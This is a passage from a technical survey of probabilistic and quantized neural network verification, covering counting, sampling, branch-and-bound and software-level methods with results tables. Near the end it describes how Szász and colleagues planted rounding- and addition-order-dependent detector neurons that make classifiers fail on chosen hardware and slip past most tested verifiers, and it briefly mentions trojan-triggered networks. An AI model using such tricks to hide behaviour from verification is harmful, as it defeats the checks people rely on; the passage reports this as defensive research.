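NPAQ then translates these rules into the standard form that SAT solvers accept. The translation adds helper variables, which can inflate the count. For example, the rule "x₁ and x₃ are both on" has one solution, but if a helper variable can be either true or false, the translated formula has two. Baluta and colleagues avoid this by counting only distinct settings of the original variables, and they prove that their translation preserves this count.

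To estimate it, NPAQ uses an existing program, ApproxMC3, which adds random constraints that divide the solutions into small groups of roughly equal size. A SAT solver lists the solutions in one group, and the program multiplies their number by the number of groups. CountingProVe also scales up from one random piece, but NPAQ's guarantee covers closeness as well. The estimate r satisfies

(true count)/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε) × (true count)

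with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This holds even when violations are extremely rare. In return, NPAQ gives up the promise of a fast answer, because a SAT solver can take exponential time.

The default settings were loose, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For a true count of 1,000, the estimate would fall between about 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. In a test on three formulas, lowering ε to 0.1 changed the counts by at most about 10% but took 16 times as long on average. The default estimates may therefore be considerably more accurate than guaranteed.

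Baluta and colleagues trained 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and turned questions about them into 1,056 formulas. NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulas with a limit of 24 hours and one processor core each. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 involved the largest type of network, and 26 involved questions about noise.

The noise questions used handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels. For each of 30 test images, NPAQ estimated how many ways of flipping a few pixels would make the network misclassify the image. In the largest network, about 13% of the patterns with up to two flipped pixels caused an error, compared with 39% of those with exactly five. The 39% figure leaves out 17 of the 30 images because NPAQ ran out of time on them.

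Brute force would have answered these questions better. There are 75,287,520 ways to flip five pixels out of 100, and running the largest network on all the resulting images takes about 4 trillion additions. A modern processor can do that in minutes and get the exact count.

The paper's other questions had up to 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, far too many to test one by one. Some concerned networks with a planted "trojan", a pixel pattern that triggers a class chosen by an attacker. Among all images containing the pattern, NPAQ estimated the share that the network assigned to that class. The smallest estimate was 0.15%, and at that rate 20,000 random images would meet the same loose guarantee. NPAQ's method has a clear advantage over random sampling only for much rarer events.

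Its results also apply only to binarized networks. Marzari and colleagues point out that converting an ordinary network into a binarized one generally changes which inputs are violations.

### Mapping the safe regions

Developers who want to retrain a network on the inputs that cause violations, or switch to a backup controller near those inputs, need to know where they are in the input region. A violation rate doesn't include this information. The exact algorithm produces it as a by-product, but is too slow for most networks.

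*Enumerating Safe Regions* introduced a faster method, ε-ProVe, which replaces the verifier with random tests. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box and labels the box safe if they all pass, or unsafe if they all fail. If the results are mixed, it splits the box and repeats the test on each part, down to a minimum size. If more than 0.5% of a box were unsafe, the chance of all 3,500 samples passing would be less than 1 in 40 million. The method therefore gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every box labeled safe is safe.

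This guarantee is weaker than a proof, so ε-ProVe is not sound. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had accepted for one small network. Two contained violations, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. Their paper gives the permitted rate as 0.05%, but the guarantee allows 0.5%, so both rates were well below the limit.

On ACAS Xu, ε-ProVe took less than half a minute per network. For property 2 on network 2_1, it returned 2,462 boxes that covered 97.47% of the region. Random sampling estimated that 99.25% of the region was safe, so the part outside the boxes was more than three times as large as the estimated unsafe part. Other rules for choosing where to cut gave between 1,613 and 31,515 boxes for the same network, with similar coverage.

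Thousands of boxes are hard to interpret or use. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, addressed this with RF-ProVe, which trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labeled random inputs. Each tree divides the region into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes that contain only inputs with the desired property, tests them with fresh samples and discards any that fail. On the hardest of their control tasks, DubinsRejoin, they aimed to cover 90% of the inputs with the desired property:

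| Method | Boxes | Coverage | Wrong points inside the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP is the only sound method of the three. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before it reached the target. RF-ProVe was not always the fastest. On a simulated moon landing, it took 59 seconds, compared with 12 for ε-ProVe, but it needed only 42 boxes, while ε-ProVe needed 440.

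RF-ProVe's guarantee is also weaker than ε-ProVe's because its 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, while ε-ProVe draws enough samples for its guarantee to hold for all its boxes at once. On two of the three control tasks, more than 3% of the points inside RF-ProVe's boxes were wrong without the fresh samples. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues did not test image classifiers because they thought boxes of pixel values mean little for safety analysis.

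## Guaranteed probabilities under continuous noise

Counting treats every allowed input as equally likely and assumes that values change in small steps. Real measurement errors usually vary continuously, and small errors tend to be more common than large ones, so engineers often model them with a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). A verifier for such noise must return lower and upper limits on the probability of misclassification that are certain to hold. Sampling cannot provide such limits, because its estimates hold only at some level of confidence.

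The main approach is branch and bound, which works reasonably well for networks with about five inputs. BaB-prob, a 2025 version that splits on neurons instead of inputs, can handle small images, but its published results still rely on sampling.

### Adding up safe and unsafe pieces

Branch and bound cuts the set of possible inputs into pieces and bounds the network's output on each one. A piece is safe if the bounds prove that the network classifies every input in it correctly, unsafe if they prove that it misclassifies every input, and undecided otherwise. An ordinary verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but a probabilistic one has to continue and compute the probability that an input falls in each piece.

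Suppose the safe pieces have a total probability of 0.90, the unsafe pieces 0.04 and the undecided pieces 0.06. The probability of an error is then at least 0.04 and at most 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. To narrow this range, the verifier splits the undecided pieces further. If 0.025 of the 0.06 turns out to be safe and 0.015 unsafe, 0.02 is still undecided and the error probability lies between 0.055 and 0.075. This proves that the network errs less than 8% of the time and refutes a claim that it errs less than 5%.

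The probability of a box is easy to compute if the noise on each feature is Gaussian and independent of the rest. For one feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

P(a ≤ X ≤ b) = ½ [erf((b − μ)/(σ√2)) − erf((a − μ)/(σ√2))]

where erf is the error function, which most mathematical software includes. Multiplying the results for all the features gives the probability of the box.

The two-feature toy network makes an error when the gap x₂ − x₁ exceeds 2.5. Suppose the noise on each feature is independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of two-thirds of a percent, so that 99.7% of it falls within ±2%. Both features stay within ±1% with a probability of 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75. The gap is at most 2 in this box, so the network makes no error across three-quarters of the total probability. The gap is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.94, so the true error probability is 0.4%.

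### Cutting the inputs into boxes

The 2024 method by Boetius and colleagues, called PV, applies this idea to boxes of inputs:

1. Start with one box that covers all the inputs, and with limits of 0 and 1 on the probability that the property holds.
2. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities.
3. Bound the network's output on each box with CROWN, a method that uses linear functions of the inputs as bounds. These are usually tighter than the fixed limits of interval arithmetic.
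4. Add the probability of each safe box to the lower limit, and subtract that of each unsafe box from the upper limit.
5. Cut the remaining boxes in two along one input and repeat.

The limits are valid at every step, so the user can stop at any time. Boetius and colleagues tested the method on property 2 of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with all inputs in the region equally likely. They used a desktop computer without a graphics card. The limits on the violation rate were:

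| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4_9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact counts took hours, so getting useful limits after a minute is an improvement. But for two of these three networks, half a second of random sampling gives a narrower range than the guaranteed limits do after an hour, although only at 99% confidence.

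In a second test, Boetius and colleagues varied only two of the five inputs of network 1_1, by up to 5% of their ranges, around 25 reference inputs. They bounded the probability of each of the five advisories, which made 125 problems. These took 21 seconds on average, compared with a reported 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, which ran on faster hardware. The two tests used different reference inputs because the original training data is not public.

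Running time depended much more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. For networks that predict income from four census variables, it barely changed between 10 neurons and 10,000. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no better at this task and may not have had more complicated boundaries between the classes. The method finished within 30 minutes for up to seven census variables but reached the one-hour time limit with eight.

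Given enough time, the limits converge to the true probability, provided the method keeps cutting along every input and the network's score is not exactly on the boundary for a whole region of inputs. The cutting rule that worked best in practice doesn't guarantee that every input keeps being cut. A variant that regularly cuts the longest side does, and it was about as fast. The proof ignores rounding errors in the probabilities.

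The method needs a noise distribution for which it can compute the probability of a box. Many common distributions meet this requirement. For correlated Gaussian noise, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent noise into correlated noise.

### Using samples to choose the cuts

Cutting boxes in half wastes effort where the network is clearly safe or clearly unsafe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, from April 2026, describes a way to place the cuts near the boundary between the two. A probabilistic hull is a box aligned with the noise distribution, so that its probability is easy to compute. Each round has five steps:

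1. Take the undecided box with the largest probability.
2. Draw sample inputs from it, some according to the noise distribution and some evenly, and run the network on them.
3. If both safe and unsafe samples turn up, discard samples whose output is far from the boundary and draw new ones.
4. Fit a regression tree to the samples. The tree divides the box by cutting one input at a time, and chooses cuts that leave similar outputs on each side, with a preference for cutting long sides.
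5. Check each new box with CROWN, and put the undecided ones back in the pool.

The method uses samples only to choose where to cut. CROWN proves the limits, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but can't make the limits wrong.

The main comparison was with ProbStar, a 2023 tool that carries sets of inputs through a ReLU network and splits them where a neuron switches on or off. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the hull method gave ranges between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide, in 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar's ranges were 4.6 to 12.0 points wide and took 145 to 747 seconds. The hull method ran on a graphics card and ProbStar on an ordinary processor, but the hull method was also faster on every network when neither used parallel computing.

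ProbStar still gave a tighter upper bound on the probability of safety than the hull method on eight of the nine networks, and the same bound on the ninth. For network 2_2, the hull method bounded the probability between 92.4% and 99.2%, and ProbStar between 89.3% and 98.0%. Both ranges are guaranteed, so running both tools narrows the range to between 92.4% and 98.0%.

The third competitor, a basic branch and bound that always halves the longest side, is a weak baseline. It failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. The full method by Boetius and colleagues reached ranges about 1.6 points wide in one minute on the three networks in the table above, on an older computer. The comparison is loose because those were different networks with evenly distributed inputs, but it gives no sign that the hull method is faster.

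The hull method's ranges stay several percentage points wide because it stops refining any box with a probability below 0.00001. For network 2_2, the undecided boxes have a total probability of 6.75%, so at least 6,750 of them remained.

A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs was much harder to analyze. The probability ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide and took 13 to 34 seconds to compute, compared with 36 to 83 points and 117 to 225 seconds for ProbStar. This is a large improvement, but a range 65 points wide gives very little information about whether a controller is safe.

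Unlike ProbStar, the hull method doesn't need ReLUs. On nine networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), it finished in 1 to 22 minutes, while basic branch and bound reached its 30-minute limit on seven of them.

In further tests on the aircraft and rocket networks, the rule for choosing cuts mattered most. It reduced the average width of the range from 92 points to 25 on the rocket controller and from 6.5 to 3.4 on ACAS Xu. Mixing even and noise-based samples made little difference without this rule, and no test isolated the effect of discarding samples far from the boundary. The settings also need tuning. The developers tried 250 combinations on ACAS Xu network 1_6, and that network had the narrowest range and the shortest time in the main results.

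### PROVEN: bounds without any cuts

Images have too many inputs to split into boxes, since cutting the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already computed probabilities for image classifiers without any splitting. It takes the linear bounds that tools such as CROWN produce for worst-case noise and computes how likely those bounds are to stay positive under random noise.

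The toy network shows how this works. With noise of up to ±2%, the gap g is between −4 and 4. The network is correct when the margin h₁ − h₂ is positive (ignoring exact ties). In this range h₁ is simply 5 − g, but h₂ = ReLU(g) has a bend at zero. The straight line 0.5g + 2 is never below ReLU(g) between −4 and 4, and the line g is never above it. This gives

3 − 1.5g ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ 5 − 2g

The lower bound is positive when g is below 2, which has a probability of 98.3% under the Gaussian noise used above. The upper bound is positive when g is below 2.5, which has a probability of 99.6%. The network is therefore correct between 98.3% and 99.6% of the time. (These lines hold only while g stays between −4 and 4, but the chance that it doesn't is about 0.002%.)

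Random noise is usually much less harmful than worst-case noise because the changes to different pixels partly cancel out. If 784 pixels all have the same weight a and each can change by up to ε, worst-case noise shifts their weighted sum by 784εa. For independent noise that is symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the shift in the harmful direction stays below about 120εa with probability at least 99.99%.

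The actual gains were smaller because the linear bounds become looser as the noise grows. Weng and colleagues tested classifiers for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of 3,072 values each. On an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, accepting a 0.01% chance of error raised the allowed noise from 0.027 to 0.049, a 79% gain. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the gain was only 11%. These figures are averages over ten images.

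PROVEN's results for Gaussian noise are less secure, because the linear bounds hold only within a fixed noise range and Gaussian noise can exceed any range. Weng and colleagues therefore limited each pixel's standard deviation to at most a third of the range. At exactly a third, a single pixel stays within the range 99.7% of the time. But with 784 independent pixels, about 88% of noise patterns would have at least one pixel outside it, and the bounds are not guaranteed to hold for those patterns.

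### BaB-prob: splitting on neurons

PROVEN is fast, but it can't narrow a range that is too wide. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) combines PROVEN's linear bounds with branch and bound. It splits on the sign of a neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum before the ReLU. One branch covers the noise that makes this sum negative, and the other covers the rest. The ReLU outputs zero in the first branch and its input in the second, so it no longer needs to be approximated.

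One split solves the toy problem completely. If g is negative, h₂ is 0 and the network is always correct, which contributes a probability of 0.5. If g is zero or more, h₂ equals g and the margin is exactly 5 − 2g, so the network is correct for g up to 2.5. This contributes another 0.496, making the exact total 0.996. In any ReLU network, the tool would eventually run out of neurons to split and the limits would then meet, but the number of branches can double with every neuron.

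Wang and Tsiotras tried two ways of choosing the next neuron to split. The "ordered" version works through the network from the first layer. BaB+BaBSR-prob uses a score from ordinary verification that estimates how much each split would tighten the bounds. It skips neurons whose own bounds leave their sign uncertain for more than 1% of the noise.

They added small Gaussian noise, cut off at a fixed radius, to 30 images for each network. The question was whether the correct class would outscore one randomly chosen wrong class at least 95% of the time. With a limit of two minutes per image, the share of questions that each tool settled was:

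| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers, 64 channels | 37% | 0% | 47% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

The ordered version did better on large fully connected networks, and the other version did better on convolutional ones. PROVEN took less than a tenth of a second per image, while BaB-prob's average time ranged from a fraction of a second to almost two minutes.

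BaB-prob can lose its advantage when networks have few inputs. On ACAS Xu problems from the 2025 verification competition, PV settled 92% of the questions and BaB-prob 48%. On a set of language-processing networks with 30 inputs, PV settled 42% and BaB-prob over 99%. The image tests may also understate what PV can do, because it gains speed by processing many boxes at once and Wang and Tsiotras limited it to four at a time.

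The larger problem is that the experiments used estimated probabilities, while the guarantee assumes exact ones. Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete if the probability of each branch is exact, but they estimated each one from 100,000 random samples. Branches defined by neurons are not boxes, and Boetius and colleagues had avoided this kind of splitting because the probabilities of such regions are slow to compute. Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence of more than 99.99% for over 99.5% of the settled questions. Even that may be slightly too high, because they calculate it as if the program checked only once, at the end, but the program checks after every split and can stop at the first success.

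If a statistical answer is acceptable, sampling the network directly is again much easier. Running it on 100,000 noisy images would estimate the probability to within about 0.7 percentage points at 99.99% confidence, enough to tell whether it exceeds 95% unless the true value is very close to that. For the largest MNIST network in the table, this takes about a trillion multiplications, or about a second at most on the graphics card Wang and Tsiotras used. BaB-prob answered only 57% of the questions for that network. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool for the "ground truth" when they checked BaB-prob on toy networks. Splitting on neurons would be an advance over sampling if the tool could bound the probability of each branch with certainty.

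Other analytical methods have had trouble with either scale or accuracy. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) replaces the network with quadratic constraints. In Wang and Tsiotras's tests on trained image classifiers, its method ran out of memory on every problem. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (2022) computes the output distribution through a transform that makes sums of independent variables easy to handle. According to the BaB-prob paper, this method assumes that the neurons in each layer are independent. As with QuanDA, this assumption can badly distort the result.

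Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, avoid both sampling and this assumption. They divide the inputs into regions on which a ReLU network is linear, and integrate the noise distribution over each region exactly. This works directly if the distribution is made of polynomial pieces. For a Gaussian cut off at fixed limits, they use polynomials that lie just above and just below it. This gives guaranteed bounds on the whole output distribution, but the number of regions grows very quickly. One example is a three-layer network with 12 neurons that classifies iris flowers from two measurements. They report that some sampling estimates fell outside their bounds, which is normal when the bounds are narrower than the sampling error.

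### How much the noise model matters

These guarantees apply only to the noise distribution the user chose. As with Storm, the result also depends on how the errors in different features are related. The toy network's error probability is 0.4% if the noise in the two features is independent, but 3.0% if the features are always off by opposite percentages, even though the noise on each feature alone is the same.

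The error probability can be bounded without knowing how the features are related. The gap can exceed 2.5 only if the noise on x₂ is above 1.25% or the noise on x₁ is below −1.25%. Each has a probability of 3.0%, so the error probability is at most 6.1% (summed before rounding). This upper limit is about 15 times the result for independent noise, but a laboratory that has tested its instruments only one at a time could not justify a lower one.

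Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, do this for whole networks. The user gives a range for the probability that each feature falls in a certain interval, and limits on how strongly the features depend on one another. The method carries both kinds of uncertainty through the layers. The resulting probability bounds hold for every distribution consistent with the user's information, but are generally wider than bounds for a single distribution. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues argue that relying on one precise distribution can create false confidence, and the toy network supports this claim.

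A probability is also the wrong measure if someone chooses the noise deliberately. A network that passes a 95% test may still fail on up to 5% of the noise, and an attacker needs only one pattern that makes it fail. Methods that divide the inputs into boxes can supply such patterns, since every point in an unsafe box is a counterexample. BaB-prob reports only whether the network meets the chosen threshold, so a developer would need another tool to find which noise causes the errors.

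## Checking the network as it runs: quantized arithmetic and program code

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network is a program that rounds its numbers. Rounding can remove a counterexample that exists in exact arithmetic, or create one in a region that a verifier has proved safe. Some researchers therefore check the program itself. This has worked for small networks with low-precision numbers, but general-purpose software verifiers still fail on most floating-point network code.

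### How rounding flips a class

Training normally uses floating-point numbers, which have a set number of significant digits and an exponent. Developers often quantize the trained network, converting it to a coarser number format to save energy and memory. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, give the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, designed to run 8-bit networks. Many quantized networks use fixed-point numbers, which are all multiples of one step. With three bits after the point, the step is 1/8, so the format includes 3.25 but not 3.3.

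In exact arithmetic, the two-feature toy network outputs the correct class A unless x₂ − x₁ exceeds 2.5, and its tolerance for continuous noise is 1.25%. Suppose the deployed program stores only whole numbers and drops the fraction:

| Noise on x₁ and x₂ | Exact inputs | Exact h₁ and h₂ | Exact class | Stored inputs | Program's h₁ and h₂ | Program's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1%, +1.1% | 98.9, 101.1 | 2.8, 2.2 | A | 98, 101 | 2, 3 | B (wrong) |
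| −1.9%, +0.9% | 98.1, 100.9 | 2.2, 2.8 | B (wrong) | 98, 100 | 3, 2 | A |

Noise of −1.1% and +1.1% is within the tolerance, so a verifier for exact arithmetic would correctly prove that it causes no error in the exact network, but the program still makes an error. Noise of −1.9% and +0.9% is a counterexample for the exact network but not for the program.

The rounding rule matters as much as the number of bits. If the program rounded to the nearest whole number, the proof at ±1.25% would still hold, because the smallest stored x₁ would be 99 and the largest stored x₂ would be 101. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose output must be at least 2.7. For one input, the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits, the output is about 2.69 if the program drops the remaining digits and 2.75 if it rounds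 to the nearest step.

### Turning the network into a checkable program

In 2021 Sena and colleagues extended their 2019 method for CUDA networks to C programs, using the model checker ESBMC. FANNet needs the network in nuXmv's modeling language, but here the C code itself is the model. For the toy network with noise of up to ±2%, it could look like this:

```
float x1 = nondet_float();
float x2 = nondet_float();
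assume(x1 >= 98 && x1 <= 102);
assume(x2 >= 98 && x2 <= 102);

float h1 = relu(x1 - x2 + 5);
float h2 = relu(x2 - x1);
assert(h1 >= h2);
```

`nondet_float` stands for any value at all, and ESBMC searches for values that satisfy the `assume` lines and break the `assert` line.

Song, Manino and colleagues (2021), in *QNNVerifier*, turned the method into an open-source tool with five steps:

1. The tool converts a trained network from a common format, such as ONNX or Keras, into C.
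2. The user adds the assumptions and the assertion.
3. An analysis program called Frama-C carries the input ranges through the code with interval arithmetic. The tool adds the resulting range of each neuron as a further assumption.
4. The tool replaces ordinary arithmetic with functions that reproduce fixed-point rounding, and replaces smooth activation functions with lookup tables.
5. ESBMC translates the program into equations and has an SMT solver look for a counterexample.

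The ranges from Frama-C made some checks up to 100 times faster when the property held, but made no clear difference when a counterexample existed.

Lookup tables are necessary because SMT solvers handle a ReLU as a simple if-then-else but struggle with curves. If a function's steepest slope is λ over an interval of length L, a table with an error of at most ε needs

N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

evenly spaced entries. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 0.25, so covering −20 to 20 with an error of at most 0.01 takes 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries.

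The check is exact if the deployed program uses the same table. Otherwise, the table can change the result. In one of Sena and colleagues' 156 comparison runs, a table with steps of 0.1 produced a counterexample that disappeared with steps of 0.01. With steps of 0.001, every run that had previously found a counterexample ran out of memory. They chose steps of 0.01 and confirmed the counterexamples by running them through a MATLAB version of the network that doesn't use tables. A "safe" result can't be confirmed this way, since there is no single input to run.

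### Results on 52 small test cases

The 52 test cases are 52 robustness properties of two small networks. One network identifies iris species from four flower measurements, and the other recognizes vowels in images of 5 by 5 pixels. Each property covers a box of inputs around a typical example, and Sena and colleagues checked it with numbers of 8, 16 and 32 bits:

| | Iris | Vowels |
|---|---|---|
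| Neurons per layer | 4, 7, 3 | 25, 10, 4, 5 |
| Activation function | tanh | sigmoid |
| Properties | 27 | 25 |
| Counterexamples at 8 bits | 4 | 15 |
| Counterexamples at 16 bits | 3 | 19 |
| Counterexamples at 32 bits | 2 | 19 |

The 156 runs gave 62 counterexamples and 94 "safe" results. Most finished within minutes. In the vowel images, the 8-bit counterexamples had obvious changes in a few shades of gray, while the 32-bit ones had faint noise across the whole image.

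A result for one word length often did not hold for another. Across every length from 6 to 32 bits, 10 of the 27 iris properties switched between safe and unsafe at least once. One property of the species versicolor was safe at 8 bits, unsafe from 9 to 11, and safe again from 12. Sena and colleagues suggest that such properties are close to the limit of the network's robustness, where a small change can reverse the result.

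All the iris properties were safe at 6 bits, but some may have held only because their boxes contained no representable input to check. The 6-bit format had no fractional bits, so it had no values between 0 and 1, the range of the normalized inputs.

Sena and colleagues also proved property 1 for all 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, while Marabou timed out on 13. They concluded that their method was considerably faster, but the two tools checked different networks. To avoid overflow, they used 28 of the 32 bits for the integer part of each number. That left four bits for the fraction, so every weight was rounded to a multiple of 1/16, which is very coarse. Their proofs apply to these rounded networks, and the comparison doesn't show how fast the method would be on the originals.

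### Is a quantized network harder to verify?

In 2020 Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is a bit-vector specification, which can combine and compare numbers bit by bit. This means the task is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE includes all of NP and is probably larger.

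The proof encodes logical statements that contain "for every" and "there is", such as "for every a there is a b such that exactly one of them is true". The network outputs a as the constant 01, where the first bit is the value of a when it is false and the second is its value when it is true. The input b also has one bit for each case. The specification requires a and b to differ in every bit, and the input b = 10 satisfies it. This single input contains the right choice of b for both values of a.

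Each additional "for every" variable doubles the number of cases. With 20 such variables, each number needs 1,048,576 bits, but that width can be written in seven digits. The proof depends on the numbers being much longer than the problem's description, and no real network uses numbers this long.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that the result applies only in a narrow case. If the network is already quantized, verification is NP-complete even with bit-vector specifications. It becomes PSPACE-hard only if both the specification works on bits and the bit width is a separate part of the problem, so that a short description can specify enormous numbers. With linear conditions, the problem is NP-complete either way. "The correct class has the highest score" is a linear condition, so the search for misclassifying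 noise is in the same complexity class for quantized networks as for exact ones.

This also explains why the experiments don't contradict the theory. Sena and colleagues found little connection between word length and running time from 16 bits upward, and described this as contrary to the theory. But the theory is a worst-case result about numbers of unlimited width, so it doesn't predict how running times at 32 and 16 bits will compare.

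### Three speed-ups and their effect

Quantized networks can still be harder in practice. Henzinger and colleagues' networks round each weighted sum down and clamp it between zero and a maximum, which turns the ReLU's straight line into a staircase with many small steps. The linear methods that work well on ordinary ReLU networks are very inefficient on it. The researchers instead translated the whole network into bit-level constraints for an SMT solver, and used interval arithmetic to simplify them. They proposed three improvements to an earlier translation:

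- **Removing dead branches.** If a neuron's sum is never positive within the noise bound, its output is always zero, and the solver doesn't need to consider the other cases.
- **Using fewer bits.** A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers could need 23 bits. If interval arithmetic shows that the sum stays between −100 and 100, 8 bits are enough.
- **Reusing multiplications.** If the network needs both 3x and 6x, the solver can get 6x by shifting the bits of 3x one place to the left.

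The test used a 6-bit MNIST digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. The table shows for how many images each method found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit. Lingeling and CaDiCaL are the underlying SAT solvers, and the new method used CaDiCaL.

| Largest change per pixel | Earlier method, Lingeling | Earlier method, CaDiCaL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 of 99 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 |
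| 2 | 0 of 99 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
| 3 | 0 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 |
| 4 | 0 of 97 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 |

This is a much larger search than FANNet's. Even at a bound of 1, each image has up to about 10³⁷⁴ noise patterns, and the new method settled all 99 images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it settled 87% of the images at a bound of 1 and 41% at a bound of 4.

The median time for a settled image fell from 8,803 seconds, using the earlier method with Lingeling, to 5 seconds. The claimed speed-up of three orders of magnitude is based on these figures, but part of it came from changing the SAT solver. With CaDiCaL, the earlier method's median was 2,798 seconds, so the improvements to the method sped it up by a factor of about 560. The real factor may be larger, because the medians leave out timeouts and the earlier method settled mainly the easier cases.

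Nearly all the gain came from removing dead branches. The method settled 318 images with all three improvements, 88 without dead-branch removal, 315 without the reduced bit widths, and 316 without the reused multiplications.

### Networks that behave differently on other hardware

Fixed-point addition is exact unless a number overflows, so the order of the terms doesn't matter. In floating-point addition, the order can change the result, and that order can depend on the processor, the software library and even how many images the program handles at once. Szász and colleagues exploited this weakness in 2025.

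The attack adds a detector neuron, whose output depends only on how the computer rounds, to an MNIST classifier that was 98.11% accurate. One detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right, which gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The detector switches the network to wrong answers in whichever precision the attacker chose, and accuracy drops to 0.11%.

Three other networks, called Order1 to Order3, detect the order of addition. Order3 adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a huge number such as 2²⁴. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the huge number is added before the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting the huge number leaves 0. Order1 gave wrong answers in PyTorch on a graphics card when it processed one image at a time, but worked normally on batches of ten.

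The researchers then checked whether eight verifiers would detect the hidden behavior:

| Verifiers | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

The failures on Order3 are the least worrying in practice, since none of the eight computing environments Szász and colleagues tried triggered its wrong answers. They argue that a verifier should detect these anyway, because it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use.

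A claim that no misclassifying noise exists is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the number format, the rounding rule and the order of operations. In a network without a planted detector, these choices usually change the outputs only slightly, which matters only where two classes almost tie. A verifier could guard against such changes by requiring the correct class to win by more than the largest possible rounding error. It could instead verify the exact sequence of operations that the deployed program uses, but Szász and colleagues expect this to be feasible only if that sequence never varies.

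Even a tool that checks source code can miss this problem. ESBMC rearranges long sums to make its equations smaller, so its results don't depend on the order of operations, which Sena and colleagues present as an advantage. Rearranging is harmless in fixed point without overflow, but in floating point it could mean that ESBMC checks a different program from the one that runs.

### Software verifiers on floating-point code

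Floating-point arithmetic can break even basic properties of a network's parts. SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|), should never fall as x rises. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate testing verifiers on the code itself.

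The benchmark contains 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each labeled safe or unsafe in advance. Eight software verifiers, including ESBMC, had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%. About one answer in five was wrong, which is far too many for a tool meant to provide proof. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

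This result is much worse than the one Sena and colleagues reported with ESBMC in 2021, but the tests were different. The earlier ones used small fixed-point networks, lookup tables, ranges from Frama-C and no time limit. Manino and colleagues kept the settings that the tools' developers had chosen for a general software verification competition. The tools may also improve as their developers gain practice with the benchmark. Most did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the group released an earlier version of it.

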